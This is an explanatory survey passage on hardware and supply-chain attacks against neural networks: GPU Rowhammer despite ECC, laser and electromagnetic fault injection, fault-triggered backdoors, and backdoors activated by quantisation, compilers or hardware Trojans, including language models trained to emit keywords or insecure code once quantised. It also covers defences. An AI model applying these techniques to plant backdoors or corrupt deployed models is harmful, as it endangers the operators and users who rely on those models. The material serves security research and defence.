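Nvidia advised customers to turn on ECC after *GPUHammer*. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It is off by default on cards with GDDR6 memory, and *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers left it off on the cards they rented out.

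The *GPUThor* counts of 387 double and two triple flips come from tests with ECC off, so they show the errors that ECC would have had to handle. Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on for the RTX A6000, the only one of the four cards they had in their own laboratory. They recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error in four banks, or about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. They estimate that the A5000 would have one every 20 minutes, but they could not test this because the cloud provider did not let them turn ECC on.

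Every uncorrectable error on these cards stops all running programs until someone resets the card. If a reset takes 18 minutes, an attacker who causes one error an hour keeps the card out of service about 23% of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to cause, the card reported that it qualified for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy.

The researchers also gained root access to the host with ECC on. The silent error was enough, even with the IOMMU on. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, so they could also use 26 of the 94 detected errors, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable cells without triggering uncorrectable errors took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

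The GPUThor paper shows this takeover working with ECC on for only one card, the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that it worked on all four. The other three are probably vulnerable too, since they had double flips, but the A4000 and A4500 had far fewer of them.

ECC is still worth turning on. Without it, an attacker could choose from more than 57,000 bits in four banks of the A6000. With it, the researchers found only one location where a wrong value was neither corrected nor reported, and an attacker who wants to damage a model quietly would have to place a sensitive weight exactly there. Most of the remaining errors stop the card, which is easy to notice but a serious problem for a system that must keep running. Operators should not rely on ECC alone when strangers can run programs on the card.

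### What Nvidia and the cloud providers have done

Lin and colleagues reported *GPUThor* to Nvidia in April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August. According to The Next Web's summary, the company now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers plan to publish the attack code on 15 November, so operators who share these cards among users have until then to prepare.

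Using both protections would stop an attacker from reaching the host through the 26 detected errors, because that route works only with the IOMMU off. It would not stop an attacker from using a silent error. The Next Web reports that no software patch exists and that the researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware.

Less is publicly known about the cloud providers. Google paid a $600 bounty for *GPUBreach*. The *GPUThor* team told the provider it had rented cards from that ECC was off, but the paper does not report the provider's response. Customers who rent these cards may therefore want to check whether ECC is on.

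### Counting activations in the memory

Newer memory standards include two stronger defences. One is refresh management, in which the memory controller counts the activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the controller has to pause so the chip can refresh rows at risk. The DDR5, HBM3 and GDDR6 standards all include it, but Hu and colleagues cite research showing that the memory controllers in processors with DDR5 do not use it.

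Refresh management, a defence against Rowhammer, can also leak information. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it as a side channel in graphics memory.

The other defence, per-row activation counting, gives every row its own counter, so decoys cannot push the real row out of a tracker. A 14-bit counter can count past 12,300 and adds less than 0.1% to a two-kilobyte row, which holds 16,384 bits. Time is probably a bigger drawback than space, because the chip has to update a counter at every activation. Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet explored the overhead of such defences on graphics cards.

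Manufacturers could also use stronger error correction. Chipkill, a scheme used in servers, handles many wrong bits in one word, but it needs more check bits and more memory traffic. Neither stronger error correction nor activation counters can be added to memory chips already soldered to a card.

### Separating users and watching for errors

Operators of existing cards can keep customers' data apart with two Nvidia features. Multi-Instance GPU divides a card's memory so that two customers never share a bank, and confidential-computing mode gives each customer the whole card. Lin and colleagues expect both to prevent one customer from corrupting another's model in the way they demonstrated. Renting out whole cards costs more because part of each card may sit idle.

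This separation does not protect the host from the customer's own program. The *GPUBreach* takeover needs no second user on the card, so a workstation that runs a downloaded program is also at risk. Randomising where the driver places data, or delaying the reuse of freed memory, would make it harder for an attacker to place a model or page table on a weak memory cell. Either defence could slow programs or use more memory.

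Error monitoring adds little overhead and could work well against a crude attack. On the A6000, *GPUThor* caused about 600 single flips with ECC off for every uncorrectable error with ECC on. An attacker who hammers a whole bank in search of a double flip will therefore probably cause hundreds of corrected errors first. The card even logged the silent triple flip as a corrected error.

However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Any user can read it, so it also helps attackers find weak cells. A careful attacker who already knows where those cells are would set off far fewer alarms. Checksums of the weights could catch some of the errors that ECC misses, but they do not protect page tables.

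### DDR5 and the memory in embedded boards

DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, meant to keep densely packed memory reliable. It hides single bit flips from the rest of the computer. Lin and colleagues cite two attacks that still caused visible flips in DDR5, *ZenHammer* (2024) and *Phoenix* (2026). They also cite *ECC.fail* (2025), which attacked DDR4 servers with ECC. HBM3, used in Nvidia's H100, and GDDR7, used in its RTX 5090, have similar on-chip correction. This correction probably makes attacks harder, but it can also hide how vulnerable the underlying memory cells are.

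Many embedded boards that run larger models, such as the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson series, use LPDDR memory. The LPDDR4 threshold of 4,800 activations is less than half of DDR4's. In 2018, researchers used the graphics unit of a phone's processor to flip bits in LPDDR3, and Lin and colleagues report that others have flipped bits in LPDDR4 and later generations.

Published Rowhammer tests against a model on an embedded board are hard to find, so the risk there is uncertain. The physical weakness clearly exists. Heat makes DRAM cells leak faster, and a board inside a car or a factory cabinet can get much hotter than a graphics card in a laboratory. But the attacker has to run a program on the device, which is possible on a phone or a car that installs other companies' apps. If a camera runs only its manufacturer's software, the attacker must find another flaw first.

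Microcontrollers, the smallest devices, are usually safe from Rowhammer because they keep weights in flash memory and activations in SRAM, which holds each bit in a small circuit that needs no refresh. An attacker has to disturb the chip physically to flip bits in either memory.

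## Laser, electromagnetic, clock and voltage attacks on running devices

An attacker who can get close to a chip can cause faults without Rowhammer by using a laser flash, an electromagnetic pulse, or a brief change to the clock signal or supply voltage. These methods can disturb any kind of chip, including microcontrollers that keep their weights in flash memory. They can also disturb a calculation as it runs, so a device can give a wrong answer while its stored code and weights are intact.

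### What each method disturbs

Clock and voltage attacks make a circuit miss its deadline. Suppose a chip runs at 32 MHz, which gives a clock tick every 31 nanoseconds, and its slowest circuit needs 25 nanoseconds to finish. If an attacker inserts an extra tick after 15 nanoseconds, the chip stores an unfinished result. The attacker can also cause a dip in the supply voltage that slows the circuit, like the accidental dips described earlier. If the circuit then needs 35 nanoseconds, it misses the normal tick. Both cases are timing violations. A timing violation in an arithmetic unit produces a wrong number. In the part of a processor that fetches instructions, it can turn an instruction into one that does nothing useful, so the program effectively skips it.

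In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker sends a short burst of current through a small coil held close to the chip. The changing magnetic field passes through the plastic package and induces voltages in the chip's wiring, which can flip stored bits or corrupt data and instructions as they move through the chip. In a laser attack, the attacker first opens the package so that the light can reach the silicon, where it frees electric charge and can flip a single bit.

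| Method | Usual faults | Access needed | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Skipped instructions, timing violations | The clock input or the circuit that controls it | Exact in time, but affects everything on the same clock | Low |
| Voltage glitch | Skipped instructions, timing violations | The supply line, often after removing capacitors that steady it | Good in time, but affects everything on the same supply | Low |
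| Electromagnetic pulse | Skipped instructions, changed values | Very close to the chip, with the package closed | One region of the chip | Low to medium |
| Laser | Skipped instructions, single changed bits | Opened package | Down to one bit | High |
| Malicious circuit on a shared FPGA | Timing violations, duplicated values | A rented part of the same chip | Affects the shared supply | Low |

*How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* notes that the injection devices often cost less than a thousand dollars. Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, built a compact electromagnetic set-up that used a $200 milling machine to move the coil. After three days of work, about 1% of its pulses succeeded against a chip that did not run a neural network. Equipment is therefore a smaller obstacle than the time and skill needed to find the right place and moment to inject a fault.

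### From disabled neurons to chosen bits

*DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) describes the first physical fault attack on parts of a neural network. The researchers opened an 8-bit microcontroller and fired a laser at it while it computed activation functions, the simple non-linear steps that follow each unit's sum. The sensitive area covered about 0.04% of the chip.

Skipping one instruction had a predictable effect on three of the four functions tested. A ReLU always returned zero. A sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, returned 1 − y instead of y because the program had failed to reverse a sign, so an output of 0.95 became 0.05. The hyperbolic tangent, a similar function that ranges from −1 to 1, returned −y. With softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, the device returned either nothing or invalid values.

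Breier and colleagues then simulated these faults in networks that read handwritten digits. To change the answer more than half the time, an attacker had to fault at least half of the units in the last hidden layer if those units used a sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, and at least three quarters if they used a ReLU. The ReLU is probably less sensitive because many of its outputs are already zero. In a layer of 80 units, even the easier attack would need about 40 well-timed faults during a single classification, whereas the real experiment injected only one fault per activation function.

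Skipping a step in a loop does more damage because it can cancel many calculations at once. In 2023, Gaine, Moëllic, Potin and Dutertre used electromagnetic pulses and a laser to attack a small 8-bit image classifier running on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026), a single pulse could cause a wrong prediction by ending a convolution early, corrupting a bias or changing an activation function. Some faults also had what *The Weight of a Bit* describes as a "memory effect", which left the calculation in a persistently wrong state.

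Attackers can also target the softmax loop, which computes a value for each class in turn and adds it to a total. In 2022, Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino used a clock glitch to end this loop after the first class. The other classes kept a value of zero, so the first class received the whole probability, whatever the picture showed. Lee, Kim, Hong and Ha repeated the attack on a Cortex-M4 in 2025. The attacker can force only the class that comes first in the program's list.

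Other researchers have targeted the weights. Hommes and colleagues report that *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) and a 2023 follow-up used a laser to set bits to 1 while a 32-bit microcontroller loaded weights from its flash memory. An attacker can do more harm with fewer faults by choosing the most important bits, as in the bit-flip searches described earlier.

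The same kind of fault can help steal a model. The attacker forces a bit to 1 and runs many suitable inputs. If any answer changes, the bit was 0, and if none does, it was probably 1 already. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues used a laser to extract weights from a microcontroller. The process is slow because the attacker learns about one bit at a time, but it gives exact bits rather than just a model that behaves similarly.

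### Faults in accelerators

Bhasin, Jap and colleagues, in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested a commercial USB accelerator. They treated it as a black box and sent electromagnetic pulses at it while it computed convolutional and fully connected layers. Hommes and colleagues report that 21% of the injections succeeded and that the misclassifications were repeatable. The attacker did not choose which wrong answers the stick gave. In 2025, this was good evidence that an attacker can disturb an accelerator without knowing its internal design.

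Attackers who know the design have more control. Many FPGA accelerators compute class scores in a fixed order, so the timing of a glitch determines which class it affects. Ordonez and Yang used this in 2024 to steer predictions towards several classes. In 2025, Malik, Aydin and Aysu used a single clock glitch to make an accelerator skip a chosen class when searching for the highest score. These researchers could modify the clock inside their own test designs, which an attacker usually can't do with a finished product.

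An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still do harm by causing many faults. Lee and colleagues describe such an attack on an FPGA accelerator, in which glitches in only 0.1% of the clock cycles reduced accuracy significantly. At 100 million cycles a second, that is 100,000 disturbed cycles a second.

### One tenant disturbing another

On a shared FPGA, an attacker can cause faults remotely with their own circuit. All the circuits on the chip draw power from the same supply network. When many elements in the attacker's circuit switch at once, demand for current rises faster than the supply can meet it, and the voltage dips. This slows the logic in another customer's accelerator, so its signals may arrive too late for the next clock tick.

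Lee and colleagues cite two demonstrations from 2021, *DeepStrike* and *Deep-Dup*. The faults were either random or duplications, in which the accelerator reuses one value in place of the next. If the weights 0.4, −0.7 and 0.1 should arrive in turn, a duplication fault could deliver 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Every value is in the normal range, so a check for extreme numbers would not catch the fault.

A second circuit on the same FPGA can measure small changes in the shared voltage, which reveal when the victim is computing a particular layer. This gives a remote attacker some of the timing information that a physical attacker gets from a probe. The method works only if the provider puts two customers on one chip, so renting out whole FPGAs prevents it.

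### Four number formats under one pulse

An electromagnetic pulse can corrupt thousands of weights at once, whereas bit-flip searches look for the most damaging bits. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou compared how well 32-bit floating-point, 16-bit floating-point, 8-bit integer and 4-bit integer weights withstand such pulses in each of four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11).

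The researchers loaded the weights into a separate memory chip in blocks of up to 4 megabytes and applied a single pulse to each block. They then read the damaged block back and put it into a copy of the model on an undamaged graphics card. This produced 352 damaged models, which they tested on 4,096 ImageNet pictures. A pulse changed a similar share of the bits in each format, between 6% and 7.5% on average, so the large differences in accuracy come mainly from how each format responds to the changed bits.

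The table gives the accuracy after a pulse hit weights from the front, middle or back of a network. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Model and weight format | No fault | Front hit | Middle hit | Back hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
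| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

The floating-point ResNets also fell to about chance accuracy. The one floating-point exception in the table is the last block of the 16-bit VGG-11, which held only 1.4 megabytes.

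Floating-point models collapse largely because the pulse creates NaNs, which are undefined values. A 32-bit number is a NaN when all eight exponent bits are 1 and its fraction is not zero. The pulse often overwrote whole bytes with ones or nearly all ones. The first byte holds the sign and the top seven exponent bits, and the next byte holds the last exponent bit. If the first byte of a weight of 0.3 becomes all ones, the weight becomes a NaN because its last exponent bit was already 1. The last exponent bit of 0.6 is 0, so the same fault turns it into about −2 × 10³⁸.

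In the 32-bit models, 1.27% of the weights in an average block became NaN, or about 13,000 in a full block. The largest layer of VGG-11 has 4,096 units with 25,088 weights each, so a full block holds the weights of roughly 42 units. One NaN among a unit's weights makes its whole sum NaN. Some software turns that NaN into zero at the ReLU, but otherwise it spreads to every unit in the next layer, and the network produces no usable scores. The enormous weights can ruin the sums even when the software zeroes the NaNs.

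Only 0.10% of the weights became NaN in the 16-bit models. *The Weight of a Bit* attributes this to the smaller number of exponent bits, but fewer bits should make an all-ones exponent more likely. The position of the overwritten bytes is a better explanation, because the damage followed a regular pattern across the memory. Even so, 0.10% of a full block is about 2,000 invalid weights, and these models also collapsed.

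The often-quoted figure of about 70% accuracy for 8-bit VGG-11 after a pulse applies only to hits in the middle of the network, even though integers have no invalid values. One very large layer holds most of the model's weights, and a pulse changed only about 0.6% of them. The early convolutional layers are small enough to fit in one block, and damage there reduced accuracy to 0.15%, so an attacker who can choose when or where to strike would target those layers.

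The pattern of damage also helped the integer models. *The Weight of a Bit* describes a byte of all ones as the largest possible weight, but in two's complement it stands for −1, and the other common value stands for −2. Both are close to zero on a scale from −128 to 127, so many of the damaged weights had almost no effect. A different memory chip might produce −128 or 127 instead, and the integer models could then do considerably worse. Using 8-bit weights is sensible because it removes the NaN problem and saves memory, but this experiment does not show that it protects against an attacker with a probe.

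### LATCH: a fault as a trigger

Hommes and colleagues used much smaller faults to gain much more control. In their attack, LATCH, an attacker plants a backdoor in the model before the device reaches its user. A pulse that hits the chip at the right moment then produces a particular wrong value in the middle of the calculation, and that value triggers the backdoor. Without the pulse, the device behaves normally. In the Rowhammer backdoor described earlier, by contrast, a fault planted the backdoor and a pattern in the picture triggered it.

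The attackers study an identical chip to find a fault that changes one byte the same way each time, then build a backdoor that this fault triggers. For example, a well-timed pulse changed one output of a convolutional layer to 127, the highest value an 8-bit integer can hold. Such an error doesn't change an unmodified model's prediction, but it makes the backdoored model output the attacker's chosen class.

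The experiments tested 8-bit networks on two boards with Cortex-M4 microcontrollers, one for electromagnetic pulses and the other for voltage glitches. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how often an attempt produced the intended fault.

| Dataset | Where the fault occurs | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One pixel, while the program copies the picture | 34.3% | 32.2% |
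| MNIST | Output of the first convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Output of the second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| MNIST | One multiply-accumulate instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Output of the second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100% |

Whenever the fault had the intended effect, the backdoor produced the chosen class. A failed attempt usually leaves the answer unchanged or restarts the chip, so the attacker can try again. When the attack targeted a single multiply-accumulate instruction, half of the first successes came within six attempts. At a 5.8% success rate, an attacker would need 17 attempts on average. The voltage results look better, but that board was made for glitching experiments, and its chip ran at less than a quarter of the other chip's clock speed, which makes precise timing easier.

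The planted backdoors were then tested against four well-known detection methods. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that forces every picture into one class. STRIP blends a suspicious picture with others and flags it if the prediction stays the same. Activation Clustering looks for a separate group of unusual activations within a class, and ABS stimulates individual units to see whether any one can force a particular prediction.

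All four methods detected the backdoor triggered by a pixel in the MNIST model, and three detected it in the CIFAR-10 model. When the trigger was in the first convolutional layer, three methods detected it on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. When it was in the second layer, only Activation Clustering detected it on MNIST, and no method did on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse and STRIP look for a trigger in the input image, which doesn't change when the trigger is in a layer.

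Hommes and colleagues also adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during the test. The adapted version detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly every clean image. They believe a better adaptive defence is possible, which seems likely because a defender who knows which value the fault produces could test for it directly. However, a defender would have to test many possible values in many places.

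To use LATCH, an attacker must tamper with the model beforehand and then bring equipment to the device every time the trigger is needed. It would suit attacks on a device that someone can approach unobserved and that makes occasional important decisions, such as a camera at a locked door, but would be poorly suited to attacks on passing cars.

### Detecting the disturbance

Many chips already monitor their supply voltage and restart if it falls too low. A faster detector can catch shorter dips, and a clock monitor can compare the external clock with an oscillator inside the chip. If the limits are too tight, ordinary interference, such as from a motor starting nearby, will also trigger these detectors, so the designer has to balance missed attacks against unnecessary restarts.

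Lee and colleagues describe a more general detector that uses a small encryption circuit as a sensor. The circuit repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a number, which should return to its original value. Because ciphers are very sensitive to errors, almost any fault changes the result, and the chip can then stop processing. The detector added 5.9% to the chip's area and caught all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches in tests.

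If a detector caught 100,000 independent pulses of the same kind without a miss, its miss rate for such pulses would be below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence about how well it detects other kinds of pulse. A laser or a fine electromagnetic probe can disturb one part of the chip without affecting the detector. Several detectors spread over the chip would cover more of it but cost more. An attacker can also trigger repeated alarms to stop the device from working.

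### Moving the target and checking the result

Random delays make it harder to hit a chosen instruction. Suppose the instruction is equally likely to fall on any of 100 clock ticks, and only a pulse on the right tick works. An attack that succeeded 13% of the time would then succeed 0.13% of the time, and the average number of attempts would rise from about 8 to about 770. At 32 MHz, the average delay would be about 1.5 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a small device needs to classify an image.

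The program has to vary its timing throughout the calculation, because an attacker can get around a single delay at the start by watching the chip's power use and injecting a fault when a familiar pattern appears. An accelerator can also compute its multiplications in a random order and on randomly chosen units. Lee and colleagues describe such shuffling as a defence against side-channel attacks, and some designs needed about twice the area and power or more to keep the same speed. Shuffling should also make faults harder to aim, but random timing offers little protection when many different faults would serve the attacker equally well.

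Programs can also repeat critical steps and compare the results. Hommes and colleagues did this with random numbers, so that one repeated fault would be less likely to produce the same error twice. A multiply-accumulate step computes a·b + c. The protected version picks a random number r and calculates

((a + r)·b + c) − r·b

which gives the same result. With a = 5, b = 3 and c = 2, the answer is 17. If r is 4, the program computes 29 − 12, and if r is 10, it computes 47 − 30. It does this twice with different random numbers and raises an alarm if the answers disagree.

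They tested a similar check on the code that copies the picture into memory. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% set off the alarm, and none produced an undetected fault. Two well-chosen faults in quick succession could still defeat the check. Their pulse generator recovered too slowly to test this, but faster ones are commercially available.

The protection replaces each multiply-accumulate instruction with ten instructions, which makes the part of the program where protection matters most about ten times slower. If these instructions take 80% of the running time, the whole model takes about 8.2 times as long. Protecting a step that takes only 1% of the running time adds about 9%, but a LATCH attacker can move the trigger to an unprotected layer.

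Some checks add much less overhead because they use a property of the calculation. For softmax, a program can count the loop's iterations and check that the probabilities add up to one. The count would reveal the glitch that ends the loop after the first class, but the sum would not, because a single probability of 100% also adds up to one.

Tamper-resistant packaging is meant to keep attackers away from the chip. Hard resin makes the circuit board slow to expose, and a fine wire mesh around the chip can raise an alarm when somebody cuts it, so opening the package for a laser attack becomes much riskier. Metal shielding can weaken an electromagnetic pulse, and extra distance between the coil and the chip makes the pulse weaker and less precise. These protections raise the device's price, and for a cheap sensor the packaging could cost more than the chip. They also worsen cooling and make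 repairs harder, and a mesh that has to detect tampering while the device is switched off needs a battery.

### From the laboratory to a product

In most of these experiments, the attacker had considerable help. Hommes and colleagues modified the program to signal when the target operation started, used a debugger to study the faults and could restart the chip automatically. A real attacker could practise on an identical chip and then use the target's power consumption to time the attack, but the published success rates do not include this step. The number-format study kept the damaged memory separate from the processor that ran the model, so it measured the effect of corrupted weights rather than the effect of an attack on a working device.

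A product also has its own housing, power supply and software, and it may run other tasks that change the timing. Voltage attacks often require changes to the circuit board. Electromagnetic attacks avoid these changes, but the probe must be very close to the chip, so the attacker usually has to open the housing. The experiment on Intel's accelerator comes closest to ordinary use, because the researchers attacked a finished commercial device without knowing its internal design. They still worked on a laboratory bench.

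Physical fault attacks on other products show that these obstacles can be overcome. *Attacking Hardware AES with DFA* (2019) reports that an attack using voltage faults recovered 278 encryption keys from Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld games console, in a matter of hours. A console's owner can repeat an attack in private until it works, and a recovered key stays useful. Stealing a model's weights offers a similarly lasting reward. A forced misclassification, however, usually affects only one picture, and the attacker has to be at the device when that picture matters.

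## Tampering with chips, conversion tools and model files before deployment

Attackers who alter a model or a chip before it reaches the customer can affect every device that contains it, often without physical access to any of them. They have several opportunities to do this with the traffic-sign reader in a new car. Its developers collect pictures, often start from a network that someone else has trained, and convert the network to small integers with one tool and to machine code with another. They then load it onto a chip that an outside factory, or foundry, has made from several suppliers' circuit designs.

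| Step | Who could alter it | What they could change | Check that would normally catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who supplies or labels pictures | Add pictures with a trigger and a false label | Inspecting the data, scanning the trained model for backdoors |
| Downloaded weights | The publisher, or someone using the publisher's account | Edit or retrain the weights | Accuracy tests, backdoor scanners |
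| Quantiser and compiler | The tool's maker, the author of a library it uses, or a conversion service | The rounding of the weights, or the generated code | Comparing the converted model's answers with the original's |
| Licensed circuit block | The supplier, or someone who intercepts the design files | Add or rewire logic | Simulation and formal verification of the design |
| Foundry | The manufacturer | Add or rewire logic after the design is final | Factory tests, comparison with a trusted chip, imaging |
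| Firmware update | A workshop, or someone with remote access or a stolen signing key | Replace the model, or activate a dormant circuit | Checking the update's signature |

Attackers traditionally plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For the yellow-square backdoor described earlier, they add pictures of stop signs with the square and label them as another sign. The publisher of a ready-made model can instead edit its weights directly. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) did this to models that process pictures and text, then tested whether quantisation would remove the backdoors. Quantisation mostly either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. In one model that reads text in pictures, the trigger still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but failed at 8 bits. Each test used only 50 samples, so the percentages are rough.

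### Backdoors that appear after rounding

Some backdoors do not work until the developer quantises the model. Rounding shifts each weight by up to half a quantisation step, and in a model that has not been tampered with, these shifts largely cancel out. An attacker who controls training can choose which side of the midpoint between two quantised values each weight lies on, so that the shifts combine to activate the backdoor.

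Suppose quantisation rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, and a trigger in the picture sets 1,000 of a unit's inputs to 1. If the 1,000 weights are all 0.2051, each rounds up to 0.21, which raises the unit's sum by 4.9. If they are all 0.2049, each rounds down to 0.20, which lowers the sum by 4.9. The two sums differ by 0.2 before quantisation and by 10 afterwards.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, give the usual training loss for such an attack:

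L = L(f(x), y) + α·L(f(x_t), y) + β·L(f_Q(x_t), y_t)

Here f is the original model and f_Q is its quantised version. x is a picture with the correct label y, x_t is the same picture with the trigger, and y_t is the label the attacker wants. The first two terms train the original to output y with or without the trigger, and the third trains the quantised version to output y_t. The constants α and β balance the three terms. A scanner finds nothing in the original because the original ignores the trigger.

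This attack dates from 2021, and researchers have since reproduced it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) repeated it on several small image classifiers, which became vulnerable only at reduced precision. At 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) also measured success rates above 90% on three types of image classifier, at both 8 and 4 bits.

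Quantisation alone can trigger malicious behaviour in a language model. Yang and colleagues tested a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that an attacker had trained to insert a chosen keyword. The keyword appeared in 0.07% of answers at full precision and in 92.9% at 8 bits. StarCoder-1B, a model that writes code, produced secure code 49% of the time before conversion to 8 bits and 2.7% afterwards.

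Their defence, QVec, quantises the model once and records how far each weight moved, δ = Q(W) − W. It then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction and quantises them again:

W' = W − c·δ

A weight of 0.206 rounds up to 0.21, so δ is 0.004. With c = 0.5, QVec lowers the weight to 0.204, which rounds down to 0.20. A weight of 0.209 falls only to 0.2085 and still rounds to 0.21. The correction therefore changes the rounding of weights near a midpoint. These weights are the most useful to the attacker because rounding moves them furthest.

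At 8 bits, QVec reduced the attack's success rate on image models to about 5% or less. The 4-bit results were mixed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded against QVec 9% to 18% of the time, depending on how much accuracy the defender was willing to lose, but only about 5% of the time against two older defences that change the rounding method. QVec did better on a harder set of pictures, where the attack succeeded 2% to 13% of the time, compared with 37% to 39% for the older defences. The published procedure chooses the value of c with the lowest attack success among those that preserve accuracy. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, so the results may be optimistic.

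### A tampered quantiser

QVec assumes that the quantiser has not been tampered with. Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the model is clean and an attacker has altered the quantiser. Their attack, QURA, changes the code that determines whether each weight is rounded up or down. Good quantisers sometimes round a weight to a value other than the nearest one to preserve accuracy, so rounding 0.204 up to 0.21 is not suspicious in itself.

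The QURA attack creates a trigger using the small set of sample pictures that users normally give a quantiser for calibration. It rounds some weights in the direction that strengthens the response to the trigger, and the others in the direction that preserves accuracy. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most tests. On the image classifier VGG-16, its success rate was 100% and accuracy fell by 0.8%.

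Coarser quantisation helps the attacker because each rounding decision changes the weight more. In a preliminary experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose the rounding to make a white square as disruptive as possible. The square reduced accuracy much more at 4 bits than at 8.

An attacker who does not work for the tool's maker could also publish a malicious package with a name similar to a real one's, which a developer could then install. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite an attack on Python users that affected more than 170,000 people, although it did not involve quantisation.

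A developer can look for such tampering by converting the same model with a second, independent tool. If both tools round to the nearest step with the same settings, every stored integer should match. If they optimise the rounding, their results will differ even without tampering, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

### A backdoor activated by an ordinary compiler

An unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, for instance by replacing (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so their results can differ in the last digits. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the outputs of three ordinary image classifiers differed by less than a millionth, which did not change the label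 of any of the 100 test pictures.

They then built models in which such a difference changes the answer. Suppose the trigger makes a unit's sum 0.5000001 in the original model and 0.5000004 after compilation. The attacker sets the unit's bias to subtract 0.5000002. The original sum becomes negative, so the ReLU turns it into zero, but the compiled sum stays slightly above zero. The attacker trains the remaining layers to give the chosen answer whenever that unit is active.

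The researchers tested six image models with three widely used compilers, on a server processor and a graphics card. The trigger worked no more often than chance before compilation and 96.6% to 100% of the time afterwards. The original and compiled models' predictions matched on at least 99.9% of ordinary pictures. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models.

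Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Its success rate on three models fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with the 10%, 10% and 1% expected by chance.

The attack can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. When the researchers compiled one model for a graphics card with PyTorch's compiler, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 99.8% of the time. The trigger had no effect when they used the same compiler for the server processor, or two other compilers for either chip. A developer who tests on a desktop PC but deploys on another chip could miss such a backdoor.

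Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 popular public models and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. They searched for pictures on which the model's two highest scores were almost tied, so that a tiny difference could change the answer. The resulting patterns are large and nobody planted them, so they are better described as a sign of numerical fragility than as a backdoor.

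The experiments did not include microcontrollers or other embedded chips. A model that uses only integers should be harder to attack this way, because adding integers gives the same result in any order unless the sum overflows. Rescaling between layers still involves rounding, though, so some risk may remain.

### Triggers and payloads in hardware

A hardware Trojan consists of a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular value on a bus. The payload then does the damage, for instance by changing a result, leaking a key or stopping the chip. Normal tests are unlikely to produce that condition. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a test with a billion random values has about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it.

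Attacking a learned component through the accelerator is difficult because the accelerator's designer does not usually know which models customers will run. The accelerator also receives the weights in small portions, with no information about where each portion belongs in the network.

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a hardware Trojan that can be programmed after the product is on sale. The attacker builds it into the accelerator with its memory empty, then later extracts the model from a device and calculates which few weights to change. The attacker loads the new values into the Trojan through a software update or during a workshop visit.

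The researchers put their Trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator that customers load onto an FPGA. Xilinx encrypts the design files, but known weaknesses in the encryption standard make it feasible to recover, change and re-encrypt them.

The Trojan's trigger compares the memory address of each incoming portion of data with a stored list. When an address matches, the payload replaces selected rows of weights with malicious ones as they enter the chip. The model in main memory never changes, so checking the stored file does not reveal the attack. The malicious weights form a backdoor with its own trigger, a square pattern covering 6.25% of the picture, which makes the network classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign.

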